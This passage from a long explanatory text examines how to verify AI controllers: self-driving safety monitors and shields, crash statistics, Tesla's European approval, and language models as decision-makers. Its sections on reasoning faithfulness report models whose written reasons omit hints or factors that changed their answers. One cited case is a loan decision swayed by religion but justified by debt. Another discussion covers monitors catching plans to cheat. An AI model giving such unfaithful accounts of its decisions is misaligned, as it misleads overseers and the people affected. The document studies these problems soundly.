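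Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, rejects the pure end-to-end approach. Its vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that "Even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate". Waymo still trains its model end to end, and the model's parts exchange learned codes that people can't read. But according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the model also produces compact descriptions of objects, their attributes and the layout of the road. The company says these descriptions make it possible to check the system's correctness and safety during driving.

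A separate onboard layer then checks every path the model proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks those that break a limit or risk a collision. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this layer "AI-based" and mentions reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. People may therefore be unable to read the learned component that decides whether a path breaks a traffic law, even though they can read the law itself. Waymo offers no proof about this layer in either account.

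NVIDIA's system for the Mercedes-Benz CLA runs two complete sets of driving software in parallel. NVIDIA says that an end-to-end network does the core driving and a "classical safety stack" provides guardrails. On its product page, NVIDIA calls the second stack safety-certified and says that it covers perception as well as planning, so it might detect a car that the network had missed. NVIDIA doesn't explain in its announcement how the system resolves disagreements between the two. Constellation Research reports in *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* that the neural side can use Alpamayo, a model that shows its reasoning. Written reasons don't always match what determined an action, however.

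The Tesla and Mercedes systems are *Level 2*, which means a human driver must supervise them at all times. Waymo's taxis have no driver to correct a mistake.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

Engineers have a general method for using a controller that they can't verify, known as runtime assurance or the Simplex architecture. It has three parts:

- The complex controller does the normal driving.
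- The fallback is simple enough to verify but would make a poor driver. It might do nothing except brake.
- The monitor leaves the complex controller in charge for as long as the fallback could still prevent an accident, and switches to the fallback before that stops being true.

The proof has to show that the fallback keeps the car safe starting from any state in some set, and that the monitor always switches to the fallback before the car leaves that set. It doesn't depend on the neural network, so engineers can retrain the network without redoing the proof.

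The difficult part is deciding when to switch to the fallback. If the monitor waits until a crash is seconds away, the fallback may have too little road left to stop. If it switches too early, the car keeps braking for no reason. The monitor therefore needs an exact measure of how much room the fallback requires.

### A safe following distance

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a driver-assistance technology company, introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The model is based on the legal duty to take reasonable care and expresses five common-sense rules mathematically. The first rule, "Do not hit someone from behind," covers a car following another.

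The minimum safe distance is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the speed of the rear car, u the speed of the front car and ρ the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car might still be accelerating, at up to a. Afterwards it brakes at b or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than B.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 s and a possible acceleration of 3 m/s². The rear car brakes at 4 m/s² and the front car at 8 m/s².

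1. Before it starts braking, the rear car covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 m, plus about 0.4 m from accelerating.
2. It is now moving at 21.5 m/s and needs 21.5²/8 = 57.8 m to stop.
3. The front car stops within 20²/16 = 25 m.
4. The safe distance is 10.4 + 57.8 − 25 = 43.2 m, or slightly more than two seconds of driving.

Comparing where the cars stop is enough because the front car brakes harder. After their speeds match, the front car is slower, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the beginning or at the end.

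RSS also specifies what to do when the gap becomes too small. For ρ seconds the rear car may do anything except accelerate faster than a. It must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again, and if it stops before then, it must stay stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction over successive unsafe gaps that a car following this rule never hits the one in front.

A monitor can use this formula directly. Suppose a network is driving a car 50 m behind another, both at 20 m/s, and begins to accelerate at 3 m/s². The gap hardly changes at first, but the safe distance grows quickly with speed. After just under 0.4 seconds, the car is travelling at 21.1 m/s, and both the gap and the safe distance are about 49.8 m. The monitor now has to start the braking response, although an ordinary driver would see nothing alarming.

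*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model, describes b as the strongest *comfortable* braking of the rear car, so an emergency stop leaves some margin. Two cars driving towards each other in the same lane must both stop within the gap between them. With the numbers above and both braking at 4 m/s², they need about 136 m. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) presents formal safety theorems for both situations.

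In traffic, the car applies the rule to each nearby vehicle separately and obeys the strictest limit on its acceleration. This works only because the limits never conflict. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another vehicle approached fast from behind, a car in the middle of a queue might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

### What the formula assumes

The 8 m/s² figure is an assumption about how hard the front car can brake. If that car can brake at 10 m/s², it stops in 20 m instead of 25 m, and the safe distance becomes 48.2 m. A car following at 43.2 m would hit it at about 6 m/s. A very high value for B would cover every possible car, but it would treat each one as if it could stop instantly. The gap would then have to be 68 m, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent traffic from flowing normally. They want regulators to set these numbers, with different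 values for wet or icy roads.

Even with the right parameter values, RSS guarantees only that the car won't be at fault in a crash. A car with vehicles on every side still can't stop one of them from swerving into it. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* says that a car using RSS "will never cause an accident", which is true only if the model's assumptions hold.

The proof's most important assumption is that the sensors have detected the car ahead, because the formula needs that car's distance and speed. If the sensors are wrong, the proof is still mathematically correct but may not protect the people in the car. For example, if the car ahead is travelling at 15 m/s and the sensors report 20 m/s, the monitor accepts a gap of 43 m when the safe distance is 54 m. If the sensors miss the car completely, the monitor has no gap to check and will let the network accelerate into it.

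Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing as a separate problem, to be tested on recorded data. They want fewer than one fatality in a billion hours of driving and believe about 100,000 hours of recordings would be enough to show this, because the car would have redundant sensing systems. If two independent systems each miss a car once in about 32,000 hours, both will miss it in the same hour about once in a billion hours.

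The value of these safety checks depends on how independent they are. Fog or low sun can affect several cameras at once, so it helps to use different kinds of sensor. Waymo combines cameras with radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), while Tesla relies on cameras to observe the road. The monitor and the network also need separate perception systems, or one mistake can mislead both. NVIDIA's classical stack has its own perception. Waymo calls its checking layer independent, but the model that proposes the paths also generates "signals for trajectory validation", so the two may miss some of the same problems.

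### Computing a shield from a model

Mobileye's researchers derived their safety rule by hand, but for some systems a computer can derive one automatically, in the form of a shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) introduced a way to do this using only a specification and a simplified model of the environment. The specification uses temporal logic, which adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic, as in "always stay on the road". In the study's tests, shielded agents performed at least as well as unshielded ones, and most learned better.

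Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe a version that allows for chance. Like the designers of ACAS X, they start from a Markov decision process and have a computer work through it, but they compute the probability of an accident instead of a score. The risk of taking action a in state s, looking h steps ahead, is

risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · risk(s′, h − 1)

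where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The risk of a state is that of its safest action. The shield then blocks every action whose risk is above a threshold that the user has chosen.

Suppose a truck on an icy road is approaching a parked car. At each step it can roll one length closer or brake. Braking stops it permanently 90% of the time, and otherwise the truck slides one length closer. The threshold is 5%.

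| Lengths left | Risk if it rolls | Risk if it brakes | Category | Shield allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% | 0.1% | safe | either |
| 2 | 10% | 1% | critical | braking |
| 1 | 100% | 10% | dangerous | braking |
| 0 | – | – | unsafe | nothing |

The computer fills in the table from the bottom. With one length left, braking fails 10% of the time, and both actions exceed the threshold, so the shield allows the less risky one. With two lengths left, rolling leads to the row below and its 10% risk, while braking would have to fail twice in a row.

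Each risk in the table assumes that the truck takes the safest actions from then on, but the shield doesn't require this. An agent could take an action with a 4% risk, survive, and take another at the next step, so the risk over a whole journey can be much higher than the 5% threshold. A threshold of zero would avoid this problem, but on this road it would never let the truck move.

Like the mask in the steel mill, this kind of shield only removes options, whereas a fallback controller takes over the driving.

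### Why shields become too large to read

The safety check, or shield, is usually a large lookup table, and Rieder and colleagues consider its decisions almost as hard to interpret as the neural network's. They built shields for a simulated highway and tried to rewrite them as decision trees.

| Highway | Shield's table | As a single tree | Top-level tree | Second-level tree (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
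| 2 lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| 2 lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| 3 lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| 3 lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |

The first column of numbers shows table entries, and the others show tree nodes. With variable speed, adding a third lane made the table 65 times larger, because every new position can combine with every speed and every arrangement of other cars. Shields are also harder to compress than policies, because a shield's tree has to give every permitted action for each state instead of just one, and five actions can form 31 different non-empty lists. A shield's tree also has to be exact, since one wrong leaf could permit a collision.

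Rieder and colleagues therefore split the explanation into levels. The top-level tree only classifies a situation as safe, critical, dangerous or unsafe. A second tree, for the current kind of situation, shows which actions the shield allows. If someone asks why the shield blocked a particular action, the method lists what could happen next. In one example, a car is at position 3 and an obstacle is at position 7. Keeping the same speed would take the car to position 5, and from there even braking would lead to a collision within two steps.

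A tree of 57 nodes is much easier to follow than 232,216 table entries. Part of the reduction comes from people specifying which quantities might matter, such as the distance to the nearest car. Rieder and colleagues measured only the size of the trees and left a user study for later. The trees also explain only the shield, so a passenger could learn why the shield blocked a lane change but not why the network selected it.

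A readable shield can still have a questionable specification. The highway shields enforce a gap of 20 m at speeds of 20 m/s or more, less than half the 43 m from the RSS example. Whether 20 m is enough depends on how hard other cars can brake.

### The case for counting crashes

Another approach is to judge a driving system by how often it crashes. Crash counts include crashes caused by sensor failures, software bugs and unusual events that nobody thought to model, all of which RSS leaves out. They also measure what road users care about most. Waymo reported in 2025 that its cars had less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers, based on well over 100 million miles of driving. If that is right, it is better evidence of safety than a proof about following distance.

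Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued in 2017 that trying to show a car is safe by logging test miles was hopeless. They put the human rate at one fatal accident per million hours of driving, or about 30 million miles. A car with the same rate has a 37% chance of driving that far without a fatal accident, so a clean record over 30 million miles proves little. Testing whether a car is a thousand times safer than a human would require driving on the scale of 30 billion miles. In principle, the testing would have to start again after any change to the planning software.

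Waymo has now driven more than 200 million miles without a human at the wheel, so the lower figure no longer looks so large. By the 2017 estimate, human drivers would have had about seven fatal accidents over that distance. Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so they give useful statistics sooner. Waymo is still far from the billion-hour target.

Software changes remain a problem, which developers address partly through simulation. Elluswamy described replaying a year-old incident, in which a Tesla passed a little too close to a pedestrian, to check that a newer network left more room. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object that a simulator can be accurate for one policy and wrong for the next. The new policy might occasionally do something odd that confuses human drivers, and the simulator may not include their reaction. Tesla's simulator is a neural network, so it is hard to inspect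 for such gaps.

Mobileye also doubts that end-to-end networks can get good enough. It argues that a network may quickly reach a few hours between failures, but each further tenfold improvement is harder than the last. Its example was a Tesla demonstration with about one failure an hour. That evidence is old, and Tesla has since begun running robotaxis in Austin without a safety driver.

The value of crash statistics also depends on the comparison. Tesla's *Article 39*, the evidence it published for European approval, reports that FSD had 40–69% fewer major collisions per mile than Teslas driven manually with active safety features. The smallest difference was on local roads. Tesla acknowledges that it didn't control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that the figures don't establish cause.

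Differences in driving conditions could make FSD look safer than it is. Suppose cars crash once per million miles in clear weather and three times in rain, whether FSD or a person is driving. If 90% of FSD miles are in clear weather, FSD will have 1.2 crashes per million miles. If half of manual miles are in rain, manual driving will have 2.0. FSD then appears 40% safer, even though it is no safer than a person in the same weather. Such effects probably don't explain all of the difference in Tesla's real figures, but the published comparison can't show how much they explain. Attentive drivers also prevent some crashes by taking over from FSD, so its record measures the car and the driver together.

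Tesla also makes a weaker comparison, between FSD and a US average. Tesla estimated the average from government data on crashes in which at least one vehicle needed towing. Those data have no comparable split between highways and other roads, so the company applied the proportions from its own manually driven cars. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman points out that the average also reflects cars more than 12 years old, and he calls the report "marketing puffery". In a 2026 letter, Senator Markey's office also questions the data behind Tesla's safety claims.

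Tests by Tesla's engineers in Europe avoid some of these problems but are too small to be conclusive. They covered 793,000 miles without a collision that Tesla attributed to FSD, so we can be 95% confident only that the true rate of such collisions is below about one in 264,000 miles. Tesla drivers who weren't using Autopilot, the company's simpler driver-assistance system, had one crash per 993,000 miles in the third quarter of 2025, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Self Assessment*. Showing that FSD was at least as good would take about three million miles without a crash. EVwire reports a larger set of European data, from around 70,000 customers in five countries between April and August 2026, but those customers chose when to switch the system on.

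Tesla's robotaxis have a worse record. In February, Fortune (2026) reported five new crashes in December and January and calculated that, by Tesla's own benchmark, human drivers were about four times safer. These figures come from a small number of crashes on city streets, so they don't contradict the FSD statistics, but they suggest that results for supervised cars don't necessarily apply to driverless ones.

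Regulators can also combine statistics with written rules. *ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) treats the policy as a black box, records its behaviour and scores each run against rules in temporal logic. For a rule that speed must always stay below 20, a run with a top speed of 18 scores +2 and one that reaches 23 scores −3. The regulator can then check both the average and the worst score. The paper tests this on a Mario Kart game and a small wheeled robot. After the designers used the scores to retrain the policies, compliance rose by an average of 43.8%, but the worst violations became less severe for only three of the six rules. Like any test, the method can miss rare failures.

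### Rules for cars that learned to drive

European regulators are now deciding how much statistical evidence can replace compliance with written rules. UN Regulation 171 sets explicit limits on what driver-assistance systems may do. Tesla argues that these limits don't suit a neural network, because the car's path comes from "continuous probabilistic optimization". It therefore applied for an exemption under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, which allows exemptions for new technology that is at least as safe.

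Tesla asked for five exemptions. Two would let the car start manoeuvres such as lane changes without asking drivers to put their hands on the wheel, one on highways and one on other roads. A third would let it do so even when the monitoring system has detected that the driver is distracted. The last two concern sideways acceleration in turns and driving faster than the speed limit to keep up with traffic. To support the third exemption, Tesla says that only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes in North America, or nearly 13 million, followed a driver-monitoring warning within seven seconds.

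The Netherlands approved Tesla's assisted-driving system in April 2026, and nearly a dozen other countries have followed, according to Faisal's *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (2026). Tesla now sells the system in Europe as Tesla Assisted Driving. Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reports that the meeting to consider EU-wide approval has moved to 15 December. A vote is possible then but not certain, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026).

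Outsiders have had trouble checking the basis for these approvals. In September, Popa (2026) reported in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* that Tesla had asked European authorities to keep its safety file sealed. The same article reported that a US congressman had asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to say whether Tesla's driver monitoring works. Driver monitoring matters for the statistics as well as the rules, because FSD's safety record depends partly on drivers staying awake.

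American carmakers certify their own vehicles, so NHTSA mostly acts after problems appear. In October 2025 it opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas over possible failures to obey traffic lights and stop signs. The rule that cars must stop at a red light is simple, but a separate check can enforce it only if the car has recognised the light.

*Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that in November the Dutch vehicle authority approved Tesla's request to tighten a written limit on its network, cutting how far the software may exceed the speed limit from 50% to 10%. On a road with a limit of 100 km/h, the maximum falls from 150 to 110 km/h. Any passenger can check whether the car obeys this rule by looking at the speedometer, without knowing anything about the network. But the software can apply the rule only to the speed limit it has detected, so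 a car that misreads a 50 km/h sign as 80 could still drive at 88 km/h.

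## Language models as decision-makers: written reasons and fixed rules

In the steel mill, a language model wrote the controller but did not run it. Businesses and researchers now have language models make or recommend the decisions themselves, such as how to answer a customer or whether a purchase complies with company rules. Nobody can read such a model's weights, and there is usually no model of the world from which to prove anything about its decisions. Developers who want an audit trail mostly rely on two kinds of structure, reasoning that the model writes out before it decides and fixed rules that can overrule it.

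### Deciding when to speak

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) tested written reasoning on a small, repeated decision. An assistant follows a group conversation and chooses at each point whether to speak or stay silent. It should speak if, for example, the group has just accepted a wrong deadline. The conversations are synthetic, and only about 13% of the 173,000 decision points call for speaking.

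Most experiments used Qwen3-8B, a small open model that can reason in writing before deciding or decide immediately. The overall score is macro-F1, which gives the rare moments for speaking as much weight as the common moments for silence. A policy that never spoke would score about 0.475.

| Policy | Overall score | Spoke when it should have been silent | Silent when it should have spoken |
|---|---|---|---|
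| Not trained on the task, no reasoning | 0.096 | 98.9% | 2.6% |
| Not trained on the task, with reasoning | 0.536 | 23.2% | 57.9% |
| Trained to give only the decision | 0.620 | 27.6% | 7.9% |
| The same trained model, made to reason | 0.367 | 62.4% | 23.7% |

The best policy gives only its decision, which leaves nothing to inspect. The policy with usable reasoning missed more than half of the moments when it should have spoken. However, the test was small. Judging by the rates, only 38 of its 400 decision points called for speaking, and the decision-only policy missed 3 of them while the reasoning policy missed 22.

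These results don't show that reasoning makes decisions worse, since before any training on the task, the model spoke at almost every opportunity unless it reasoned first. The reasoning policy was hard to improve. Training on the decision alone damaged the model's reasoning. Mendi and Bent also trained the model on its own reasoning, but only from cases it had got right, which taught it little about the cases it got wrong. Reinforcement learning gave scores of 0.520 and 0.549, no real change from 0.536. The reinforcement learning method generates several attempts at the same decision and reinforces those that did better than the rest, so the model learns nothing when every attempt contains the same mistake.

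Reasoning may lower scores less in larger models. A version about four times the size, trained only on decisions, scored 0.713 without reasoning and 0.562 with it. But before training, it had scored 0.494 with reasoning, so the training does not seem to have harmed its reasoning here.

### Whether the model uses its reasoning

Reasoning that people can inspect is useful for an audit only if it is *faithful*, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the decision. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) divides faithfulness into three requirements. The reasoning must be sufficient to determine the answer, it must include everything in the prompt that affected the answer, and the model must use it, so that changing the reasoning would change the answer.

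Plausible text can fail these requirements. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model calculating the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 cm. The model writes that the long side is 16 cm, then uses the correct length, 13 cm, in a later step without comment. Its answer is right, but anyone who followed the written steps would get a different one.

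Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether models use their written reasoning. They took reasoning that had led to a correct answer, falsified one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. On school-level maths problems, the model Gemma-2-9B reached a wrong answer only 3.9% of the time, nearly always continuing as if the false step weren't there. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, the false step led to a wrong answer 40.9% of the time. Written reasoning seems to matter most when the model couldn't manage without it. This is a problem for auditors, because in routine decisions the reasoning may have little effect on what the model decides.

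Mendi and Bent ran a similar test. Cutting the reasoning off halfway changed 27.7% of the decisions, while replacing it with neutral filler changed 40.3%. Much of the effect therefore came from disrupting the model's normal way of working, which pushes it back towards speaking all the time, so the first figure alone would overstate how much the content matters. The content did have a modest influence, because the first half of the real reasoning kept some decisions in place.

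They also tried to predict each decision from the model's internal activity. For the direct policy, this worked almost perfectly before the model produced any output. For the reasoning policy, predictions were hardly better than guesses based on the conversation's text until the last quarter of the reasoning, when they became nearly perfect. This suggests that the model probably reached its decision while writing, although by the end its internal activity may partly reflect the text it had just produced.

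### What the reasons leave out

Researchers usually test completeness with hints. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint such as "a Stanford professor believes the answer is C". If the model switches to C, they check whether its reasoning mentions the professor.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites 2025 tests in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young's own tests covered 12 open-weight models and 10,276 answers that a hint had changed. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these answers, with a range of 39.7% to 89.9% across models. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, almost twice the earlier figure, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. A different method of judging the same answers raised the overall rate to 82.6%. Because the rates vary with the test and the judging method, none of them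 is a fixed property of a model.

Models acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer. A rough keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. A company that stores only what the user sees would therefore lose most of these admissions.

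Hints are artificial, but Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, found similar omissions in simulated hiring, lending and university admissions. They gave seven models pairs of applications that differed in one respect and looked for differences that changed decisions but were not given as a reason. In one pair, a sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision on a loan. The model cited the same debt-to-income ratio both times, treating it as a decisive problem in one case and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

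A rejected applicant would have received a specific, sensible reason about debt that left out the factor that made the difference. This can't happen with Anna's scorecard, because only factors on the card can affect the points. Some of the differences may have other causes, because a language model wrote the altered applications and may have changed more than intended. Arcuschin and colleagues discarded 42% of their planned factors for this reason. They also point out that an unmentioned factor isn't necessarily unfair.

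Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that leaving out a hint doesn't make reasoning unfaithful. A short text can't cover everything that happens inside a model, so it may be accurate but incomplete. In some of the models they tested, more than half of the reasoning that failed the hint test passed another test of faithfulness. When they had models answer the same question many times, one model mentioned the professor at least once in 16 attempts for nearly 90% of questions. Extra attempts made little difference for hints hidden in the formatting.

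This criticism of the hint test is fair, but it doesn't help an auditor much. The log contains one attempt, not sixteen, and the missing factor may be the legally relevant one.

Barez and colleagues accept that incomplete reasoning can still be useful for catching misconduct. If a model writes down a plan to cheat, a monitor can stop it, but innocent-looking reasoning is much weaker evidence that there was no such plan. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that used written reasoning, and 21.7% still had a method or safety argument that depended on the reasoning being faithful. Among the 35 medical papers, the figure was 40%.

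### Rules that overrule the model

Fixed rules avoid the problem of faithfulness, since the rule in the log is the one that determined the outcome. In *Policy-as-Skill*, Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026) built such a system for questions about an organisation's internal rules, the "policy" of the title. For each type of decision, the system specifies which documents the model may consult, what evidence it must cite, when a person must review the case and what goes into the log.

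The test used a small Gemma 4 model and 600 tasks, each with the correct answer "not allowed", "conditional" or "needs review". One version checked the model's citations and kept a full log, but did not change its decisions. Another also applied fixed rules that could replace the model's decision. These rules relied only on the requirements in the retrieved documents and the details of the task, whereas a shield for a car relies on a model of how traffic moves.

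The rules changed 401 of the 600 decisions. They corrected 181 wrong ones, spoiled 137 right ones and replaced one wrong answer with another in 83 cases. Overall accuracy rose from 53.8% to 61.2%, a net gain of 44 tasks. The breakdown by type of task is less encouraging:

| Type of task (150 of each) | Correct without the rules | Correct with the rules | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting conflicts between requirements | 61 | 150 | +89 |
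| Checking compliance | 95 | 98 | +3 |
| Answering questions | 61 | 48 | −13 |
| Classifying risk | 106 | 71 | −35 |

The whole net gain came from the 150 conflict-detection tasks. The correct answer to all of them was "needs review", so a rule that sent every one to a person would get a perfect score without distinguishing between them. On the other 450 tasks, accuracy fell from 58.2% to 48.2%. The drop in risk classification is too large to be due to chance, but the smaller changes in compliance and question answering might be due to chance.

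Both versions recorded everything their designers required for reconstructing a decision, and every citation pointed to a document the system had retrieved. The logs for the 137 spoiled decisions were therefore as complete as those for the 181 corrected ones. For example, if a rule sends every request involving personal data to a reviewer, and an employee makes such a request for something the organisation's documents plainly forbid, the system would answer "needs review" when it should answer "not allowed". The log would contain that answer, the right documents and the right version of the rule, and an auditor could confirm that the system had followed its rule exactly.

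Fixed rules at least produce the same mistake each time the same case comes up, so their errors are easier to find and correct. But someone has to work out the right answers independently to find those errors, because the log doesn't contain them. Here, that comparison suggests using the rules only for conflicts, as Mohsenzadegan and colleagues' advice to apply such rules selectively would imply. That would have given 412 correct answers out of 600, or 68.7%. The real benefit would probably be smaller, because the same tasks were used to identify the problem and to measure the improvement. They had also studied errors on these tasks while developing the system, and a single expert supplied the correct answers.

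### Businesses that added structure, and some that removed it

Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, has moved from free-running agents towards fixed workflows. In *Agentforce's Agent Graph*, Phil Mui, its head of engineering for AI agents, blames reliance on long prompts for "Goal drift, unpredictable outputs, and zero auditability". In one example, an agent is helping a home builder's customer fill in a form, the customer asks about the weather, and the agent forgets the form. To prevent this, Salesforce lays out the task in advance as a graph of steps and tracks the current one, while the language model handles the conversation. In October 2025, Salesforce introduced Agent Script, a readable language for writing such instructions (Salesforce, 2025).

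The company's own experience also shows how a rule can go wrong. According to Salesforce's *The "Intern" in the Machine*, its service agent at first had so much freedom that it recommended competitors' software. The company then told it never to mention another company's product, which made it useless to customers who wanted to connect Salesforce to software they already had. Salesforce eventually solved this with a looser instruction to act in the customer's best interest while remaining a Salesforce employee. Salesforce sells the tools it recommends here, and neither account gives error rates from before and after the change.

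Vercel, which provides tools for building websites, by contrast removed most of the structure from an internal agent that turns questions about company data into database queries. *We removed 80% of our agent's tools* describes the original agent, which had specialised tools and carefully managed prompts, as fragile, slow and in constant need of maintenance. Engineers replaced nearly all of this with a single tool that lets the model run any command. The company reports that the success rate rose from 80% to 100%, and that the new agent answers faster and in fewer steps.

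Mistakes in a data query are usually easier to reverse than mistakes in approving loans or deciding which patient to treat first, two tasks for which Salesforce recommends fixed steps. But better models were also a reason for the change. Alation's *Delete All the Code* gives similar reasons for simplifying another query agent. A year earlier, the data-management company had split the work among several agents because a single one couldn't handle it. As the models got better at reasoning, this structure began to limit the agent's accuracy.

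## What people and researchers can learn from a controller

People who ask for a readable policy usually hope to predict what it will do, notice when it is wrong, or work out how to fix it. Researchers don't often test whether reading the policy helps with any of these. In their 2025 evaluation, Kohler and colleagues cite the expense of user studies as a reason to look for substitute measures such as running time. The existing experiments mostly support the idea that reading a policy helps people predict its behavior, but are much less encouraging about whether it helps them notice errors.

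### Seeing the formula and missing the mistake

The largest test used apartment prices, not a controller. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total. In the first, 1,250 people estimated what apartments in New York had sold for, most of them with help from a statistical model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and everyone with a model saw the same predictions, so only the presentation of the model varied. The model used either two of the facts (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or all eight, and its formula was either shown or hidden. For each of twelve apartments, people with a model first guessed its prediction, then saw it, and then estimated the price themselves.

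People who could see the formula, which used two facts, were the best at guessing the model's predictions, as expected. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people given a black box that used eight facts, even though following them would have made their estimates more accurate.

The last apartment tested whether people would catch a bad prediction. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and the formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so the model's price was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't, and so gave worse answers, even though the faulty term was in front of them.

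A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave much the same results. In the third, people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and seeing the formula no longer did any harm. In the fourth, the harm returned, except among people who were shown a message pointing out that an apartment was unusual.

The 2021 version of the paper offers two explanations for the harm. People who had just guessed the model's high price correctly may have anchored on their own guess, or the details of the formula may have distracted them from the odd apartment. The fourth experiment left out the guessing step and still found the harm, so distraction is the more likely explanation. People who saw the full eight-fact formula also made the largest errors in predicting the model, which is consistent with distraction.

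An operator who reviews a controller's recommendations could use both remedies even if the policy isn't readable, by deciding on an action before looking at the recommendation and by having software flag unusual conditions.

### Working out what a tree will do

Studies of control policies have mostly asked people to calculate a policy's output. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (Silva, Killian and colleagues, 2019), 15 people worked out what three policies for balancing a pole would do in five situations. The policies were a decision tree, a list of rules, and a neural network that the researchers had simplified to make the arithmetic manageable. People finished faster with the tree and the list than with the network, and rated both as easier to use. When they saw the full network afterwards, they said they would have given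 up on it.

The readable tree in that study was converted from the trained policy. During training, each question in the tree gave a blend of yes and no, which lets an algorithm adjust the whole tree gradually. The researchers then replaced the blends with plain yes/no questions. This barely lowered the score on the pole task, but on a spacecraft-landing task the score fell from 98 to −88. Readers of a converted tree should therefore check that the reported test results are for the converted version.

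*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) used a harder task, in which 34 participants calculated how a policy would accelerate and change lanes on a simulated motorway. They were more accurate and much faster with a tree than with a neural network. A written description of the same tree worked about as well as the diagram. A picture of the traffic didn't help, and neither did practice, since people did best on their first attempt. On a simulated stretch of the I-94, a small tree with four leaves and a short formula at each leaf slightly outscored three neural networks and made no unsafe lane changes.

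These results are believable but not very surprising, since following a few comparisons is less work than doing dozens of multiplications. The participants had to compute an output, which is what Lipton calls simulatability, and nobody asked them whether the lane change was a good idea. *ReShap* (2026) has the same limit. It had 50 people infer the actions of a decision tree that plays Ms. Pac-Man, timed them, and asked how much they trusted the tree. It also tested only the tree, so it can't show whether another kind of policy would have been harder to follow.

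### Working alongside a readable policy

People who share a task with a controller have to read its explanations while doing their own part of the work. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) studied this in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, using a robot teammate in Minecraft that fetched materials for a house. The robot's policy consisted of hand-written trees with four leaves each.

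In the first experiment, 48 people watched recorded games that paused every two minutes for questions. Some games came with no explanation, some with a short phrase about what the robot was doing, and some with the tree, its active path highlighted. The tree helped people understand the robot's decisions and predict its next moves.

Then 30 other people built the house with the robot. The less skilled players finished sooner when they saw the short phrase, but not when they saw the tree. The skilled players were slower with explanations than without, and slower still when the display also showed how the robot was interpreting their actions. They could probably guess what a cooperative robot would do, so reading about it only took time away from building.

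*Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024) provides the cleanest test of readability. Fifty people, in five groups of ten, played a cooking game with an automated partner. Two of the groups had the same partner, a decision tree, but only one group could look at the tree between rounds. Seeing the tree did not measurably improve the score. The trees had only two and three leaves, so they can't have been too big to read. But with ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

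A third group could edit the tree between rounds. In one of the two kitchens, these players scored higher than those who only looked at the tree, and people who already knew about decision trees improved the most. Seeing a rule may not help people much if they can't change it.

The group with a neural-network partner generally scored highest. But that network already played better than the tree, earning 295 points in training in the second kitchen compared with the tree's 171, so the comparison is weak evidence about readability. In that kitchen, no group came close to the 408 points of a simple hand-written strategy in which the partners passed each other ingredients.

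### Ratings and understanding

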